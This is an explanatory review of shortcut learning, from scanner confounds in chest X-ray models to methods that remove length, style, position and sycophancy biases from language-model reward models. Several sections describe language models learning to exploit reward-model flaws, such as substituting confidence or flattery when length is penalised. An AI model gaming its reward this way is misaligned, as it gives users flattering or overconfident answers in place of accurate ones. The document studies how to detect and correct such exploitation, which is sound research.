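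A method that works at one hospital may not work at others. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* reports that existing methods could reduce performance gaps between demographic groups in the original data, but that the improvement often disappeared at five other hospitals.

### When every diseased image comes from one scanner

All these methods learn from exceptions, such as the 40 diseased outpatients. Suppose there are no exceptions, so every diseased image comes from the emergency scanner and every healthy one from the outpatient scanner. The diseased images all have a dark patch and a grainy texture, and the healthy images have neither.

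The disease may cause the patch while the emergency scanner causes the grain, or the disease may cause the grain while the scanner causes the patch. The images and labels would be the same in both cases, so an algorithm must treat the two cases the same way. Whether it relies on the patch or the grain, it will be wrong in one of them. More images from the same source wouldn't help, because those would also look the same in both cases.

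Each remedy fails when the scanner and the diagnosis always coincide. Reweighting fails because there are no diseased outpatient images to upweight. An adversary that removes information about the scanner also removes information about the diagnosis. A biased model that detects the scanner predicts every label correctly, so the main model has nothing left to learn. Harmonisation has the same limit, and *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* states that such adjustments require every biological group to appear in every batch.

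An algorithm will still produce a model, which may even be right. A network whose design makes patches easier to learn than grain would rely on the patch, but its developer would have built in an assumption about the disease, perhaps without noticing. Jabbour and colleagues' method succeeded even though age and heart failure coincided perfectly in its final training data, because it used pneumonia labels as extra information and assumed that features useful for pneumonia would also be useful for heart failure.

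New data can show with less guesswork whether a cue comes from the scanner or the disease. If healthy volunteers go through the emergency scanner and their images are grainy but have no patch, the grain comes from the scanner. Dinsdale and colleagues suggest a similar approach for adversarial training, in which the model learns to discard scanner information using only healthy people scanned on both machines, but learns the diagnosis from everyone. This assumes that a scanner affects healthy and diseased tissue in the same way.

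A single exception isn't much better than none. If only one of the 200 diseased patients had used the outpatient scanner, and the totals for each scanner stayed the same, that patient's image would get a weight of 120, so anything unusual about it would affect the whole model.

### When illness decides which scanner is used

Removing the scanner's influence can also remove information about the disease. In the two-scanner example, a model that ignores the scanner gives every patient with a shadow a 64% chance of disease, but the true figure is 82% for those a nurse sent to the emergency scanner. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) makes the same point about spurious features in general.

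Removing collection cues can also remove signs of disease. If emergency patients tend to have larger shadows because they are sicker, shadow size helps to identify the scanner. An adversary would then push the network to ignore shadow size, even though a doctor would want to know it.

In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, Kooklan (2026) found evidence that correcting for the type of scanner can remove useful information from a model's scores for knee MRI scans. Kooklan ranked the scans by each model's scores for 12 findings, such as torn ligaments, then subtracted the average rank for each type of scanner. This lowered the AUC against experts' labels by 0.038 to 0.049, depending on the model. The correction should have raised the AUC if the scanners differed only in how they produce images, so Kooklan concludes that the differences between scanners came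 mostly from the patients. Only 58 scans had expert labels, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Kooklan also tried the opposite adjustment, raising or lowering the scores according to how often radiologists' reports mentioned each finding for the type of scanner used. Agreement with the reports rose by 0.003, so a developer who had only the reports would have kept the adjustment. But agreement with the experts changed by between −0.003 and +0.002. The adjustment may have captured how often radiologists at each site write a finding down rather than how often patients have it.

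*Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* distinguishes between measurement bias, caused by the equipment, and sampling bias, caused by differences in who gets scanned. Scanning the same people at every site would isolate the equipment's effect. Dinsdale and colleagues note that such data are expensive and hard to collect in large quantities.

When the choice of scanner reflects a nurse's judgement, a hospital could keep that judgement but apply it outside the image model. The model would estimate how strongly the image points to disease, and the hospital would combine this with how common the disease is among its own emergency patients and outpatients. This works only if a shadow on the image is equally strong evidence of disease in both groups, which it won't be if emergency patients have more advanced disease.

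## How can collection cues be removed from reward models?

Most remedies for image models rely on a record of the cue, such as which scanner took each image. Most preference datasets lack such records, so developers have nothing to reweight by. Many cues are also partly real signs of quality. A longer answer may be longer because it explains more, so removing every effect of length would also remove some of the reward for fuller explanations, which raters were right to value.

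A language model trained on a reward model's scores changes its answers to raise them. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand on a test set could affect most answers after training, if the language model learns to trigger it. Testing a correction therefore requires checking whether the language model's answers improve, as well as whether the reward model is more accurate.

### Changing how people rate

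Randomising the order of the answers takes almost no effort, and it matters most for evaluators that read both answers together, because they can use the order as a cue. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes such an evaluator, trained on pairs that always put the preferred answer first. Its accuracy was 94.9% on test pairs in the same order, but would have been between 57% and 65% on pairs in random order, depending on the length of training.

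An earlier check missed the problem. The researchers swapped the answers in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But the evaluator gave an average bonus of 1.26 points to whichever answer came first. Swapping the answers reverses the part of the score that depends on content but doesn't change the bonus, so the correlation can be close to −1 however large the bonus is. The order of the answers came from how the researchers prepared the data, so the result isn't evidence about raters' own habits.

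Developers can also have the same language model write both answers in a pair, as in Community Alignment, so that the writer's identity can't predict the choice. No study seems to have directly compared reward models trained on human ratings of same-model pairs with those trained on mixed-model pairs. The closest evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs from two fixed models with pairs from a larger pool. The two settings differed by about 27% in how accurately the trained models told winning answers from losing ones, which suggests that the fixed pair supplied extra cues unrelated to quality.

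*More is Less* (2025) found a similar problem in safety training when the winning answers came from an existing dataset and language models wrote the losing ones. Keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt didn't make the trained model much harder to attack, so relevance wasn't the main cue. Using one writer for both answers avoids differences between sources but limits the variety that raters see. A developer could instead use many models and balance the data so that each model's answers win about as often as they lose.

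Having raters judge some pairs twice shows how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers on a five-point scale, and ten of them repeated their judgements three days later. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested reward models only on those marked "much better". This makes the test less noisy but leaves out close calls, where a minor cue such as formatting is most likely to decide the choice.

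Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend varying the wording and order of repeated items. But a rater who picks the list every time will still pass, as will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also meant "supportive". Detecting this requires comparing groups of raters or asking people how they understood the instructions.

### Estimating each rater's habits

A developer can estimate how much to trust each rater instead of discarding the unreliable ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores by a number θ, which differs from rater to rater. A rater with θ = 1 follows the standard model, and one with θ = 0 chooses at random. If answer A leads by 2 points, a rater with θ = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and a rater with θ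 = 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also allows for experts who reliably choose the wrong answer, which would correspond to a negative θ.

These models correct for careless raters better than for habits that raters share. If most raters favour confident answers, the ones who do so most consistently will look the most reliable. A fixed θ also can't represent a rater who is careful in the morning and tired by evening, the kind of change Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want developers to audit.

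When raters give numerical scores, a developer can correct for how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each rating as

rating = α × reward model's score + β + random error

where β is the rater's baseline and α is how strongly their ratings respond to the reward model's score. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's α and β towards the average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty of the estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 3, the rater's own estimate counts for a quarter.

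For 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, this correction reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from the raters' baselines, since knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their next rating, whatever the answer. But a rater's baseline is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out when they are compared. As long as α is positive, the correction can't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without it.

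The size of the scores still matters when a language model trains on them. In a small experiment by Raj, the uncorrected reward collapsed once training moved the language model far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. But when reward models were trained to score coherence, the method made predictions worse for two of three models related to Llama.

Pairwise choices can't reveal some differences between raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such choices don't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify them. For example, if half of all choices favour answer A, the raters could be two groups with opposite tastes or one group with no preference.

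Few methods correct for recruitment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights preference data with a method based on sortition, the practice of choosing a representative panel by lottery. It compared the resulting models using AI judges, whose choices are weak evidence of what people on such a panel would prefer. Weighting by demographic group may also miss most individual differences. Raj tested whether six traits, including age, education and politics, explained how PRISM's raters used the scale. The only clear link was between gender and the rater's baseline, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

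### Changing how the reward model learns

Most other methods target the style of the answers and use no information about the raters. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer was vague or contained jargon. *RewardExplainer* automates this approach by finding features that seem to sway the reward model and inserting them into losing answers. It carries the same risk of teaching the model to dislike something people value.

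Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to remove several cues at once. They measured each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and had GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy. Training then minimises

ln(1 + e^−(lead − λ₁ × similarity)) + λ₂ × sum of squared correlations

where the lead is the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's. Similarity is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features, so the model has to separate those pairs by a wider lead, and it can't rely on the measured features to do so. The last term penalises any correlation between the scores and a feature. Because λ₁ never exceeded 0.1, similarity could demand at most an extra tenth of a point, so the correlation penalty may do much of the work.

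The resulting scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on a similar mixture of data. But accuracy was only 46.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. A reward model's scores can have no overall correlation with style and still favor the more attractive answer in the pairs where it is wrong. The measured features also include helpfulness, which a reward model presumably should reward.

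Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, encourage the reward model to use the parts of an answer that depend on the prompt. They trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Flattery and padding vary among answers to the same prompt, so the decoder should learn to ignore them. In the researchers' analysis, training with the decoder's error gives

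new score = ordinary score − k × reconstruction error

where k sets the strength of the correction. The decoder had a lower error on the original answer than on a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. Between answers that people had compared, it favoured the winner only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the decoder hasn't copied the raters' habits, but it also means that the decoder can't tell which of two relevant answers is better.

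RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for the larger of the researchers' two reward models, although its accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good refusal can look off-topic, so they switched the correction off for the most extreme 7% or so of training pairs. They also warn that the correction may favour answers that are on topic but false.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of pairs that the reward model currently ranks by style. The method uses fixed rules to make the formatting, wording or tone of each winning answer plainer without changing its content. During training, it measures how much each edit changes the winner's lead. If the lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.5, the change is 0.7 and the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.3. An edit that reverses the ranking lowers the weight further, but never below 0.1.

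The weights need to be updated as the model trains. With a reward model of four billion parameters, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1% when the researchers updated the weights throughout training. It fell to 66.4% when they calculated the weights only once, before training, when the model had not yet learned which cues to use. With updated weights, accuracy on the hard part of the benchmark rose from 41.3% to only 50.0%.

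### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer can also adjust the scores after the reward model has produced them. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Suppose 200-word answers average 2 points and 400-word answers average 3. A 400-word answer with 3.5 points is adjusted to 0.5, and a 200-word answer with 2.8 points is adjusted to 0.8, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

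Huang and colleagues estimate how a reward model's scores vary with answer length, then subtract that curve from the scores. The correction needs no new ratings and took 30 seconds for 300,000 answers. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, and a version for headings, lists and bold text raised them by 1.86. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so if long answers really are half a point better on average, it removes that half-point too. Developers can choose to subtract only part of the curve, but they still have to decide how much of the preference for long answers is justified.

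*One Bias After Another* edits the reward model's internal representation instead. To find the direction that represents length, the researchers averaged the representations of wordy answers and of concise ones and took the difference. They then removed that direction:

new representation = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the original representation, p is the direction (with length 1), and α sets how much to remove. The tests covered three reward models from the Skywork-V2 family, one from AllenAI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

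| Bias | What the five reward models did | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured wordy answers and several newer models penalised them | Reduced |
| Uncertainty | All preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Reduced in all five |
| Position among listed options | All favoured some positions | Clearly reduced in three |
| Agreement with the user | All favoured some wrong suggestions, 24% to 63% of the time | Reduced only at a cost, such as less agreement with correct suggestions |
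| Style of particular language models | All had weak correlations with it | Judged too complex for this method |

The newer models' bias against long answers may be a side effect of earlier efforts to remove the opposite bias. The two biases that were hard to correct are closely connected to how people collect preference data, since raters often favour agreement and the answers come from particular language models.

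Removing a direction can discard useful information. The researchers measured the correlation between each reward model's preferred level of stated confidence and the correctness of its chosen answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation almost unchanged.

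*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also edits internal representations, using a sparse autoencoder to break them into many separate features. Suppressing the features related to formatting raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

### Does the language model give better answers?

Some researchers train a language model on the corrected scores. Others use best-of-N selection, in which an unchanged language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. This is a weaker test, because the language model can't learn new ways to exploit the scores. The table compares results with the ordinary and corrected reward models. The first three rows show how often an AI judge prefers the language model's answers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length.

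| Correction | Test | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length curve, Huang and colleagues | DPO training, average of four model combinations | 52.2% | 60.5% |
| Fixed penalty per character, same study | The same | 52.2% | 58.0% |
| Prompt reconstruction, Lu and colleagues | Best of 8 | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| Removing the length direction, *One Bias After Another* | Best of 64, correct answers to school maths problems | 62.1% | 62.8% |

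The length curve has the strongest result, but a simple penalty achieved most of the gain. The result also comes from a measure that adjusts for length, which favors a correction for length. The average score on eight other benchmarks was 63.2 before DPO training. It fell to 58.9 with the ordinary reward model and to 60.7 with the length curve, so the correction prevented only part of the drop. For prompt reconstruction, the win rate without the length adjustment didn't change.

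Ye and colleagues report that their method had higher win rates than three others, both with best-of-8 selection and after DPO training. Liu and colleagues didn't use their reward model to train a language model or select its answers, so the reward model's benchmark gains may not carry over to those uses.

A later test of the length curve gave less encouraging results. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied the curve to the same five reward models as *One Bias After Another*, with which it shares three authors. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter ones, and three had a stronger length preference than before. Best-of-N win rates fell for two reward models and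 rose for two.

A single curve of score against length, fitted to all prompts, can rise even when the reward model has no preference for length among answers to the same question. This happens if complicated questions get both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting the curve then creates a preference for short answers. Best-of-N selection and most reinforcement learning depend on comparisons within a prompt, so a developer should measure length bias among answers to the same prompt.

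### When removing one cue strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues object more broadly that features that sway a reward model tend to occur together, and that training still pushes the language model toward higher scores. If the developer reduces the reward for length, the language model may use a confident tone or flattery instead.

They showed this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and a Skywork reward model. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ran each setting four times.

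| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate of sycophancy didn't clearly change. A length penalty discourages caution. At λ = 8, a ten-token phrase admitting doubt lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points, so under the Bradley–Terry model, an otherwise equal answer without the phrase wins 69% of the time.

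Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage. A shift towards confidence may not explain all of it. Stated confidence rose only slightly, while accuracy fell by 15 points, and the shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the correct answer. The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show how often more careful corrections would have the same effect.

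The researchers also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule this out, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results but different starting language models. In the first, the correction works. In the second, it improves the answers but strengthens a different bias. In the third, it replaces one bias with another without improving the answers. In the fourth, it overcorrects and makes the answers worse. The outcomes differ because training leads each language model towards different answers, which the fixed test doesn't include.

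Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without another replacing it. In five, including the length curve and the method from *One Bias After Another*, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the language model's answers improved but didn't check a stated set of other biases. The remaining 13 didn't suitably measure the quality of the language model's answers.

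One proposed remedy is to run the corrected reward model with at least two language models, using best-of-N selection or a short period of training, and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Developers should also report whether the correction changes the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings the same but doubles the reward for exploiting an error, relative to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point.

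These checks cover only the features that someone measures. A language model could also drift towards the tastes of one group of raters without any change in length, confidence or sycophancy. To detect that, a developer would have to ask people from different groups, including some groups that were not among the original raters, to compare the model's answers from before and after training.
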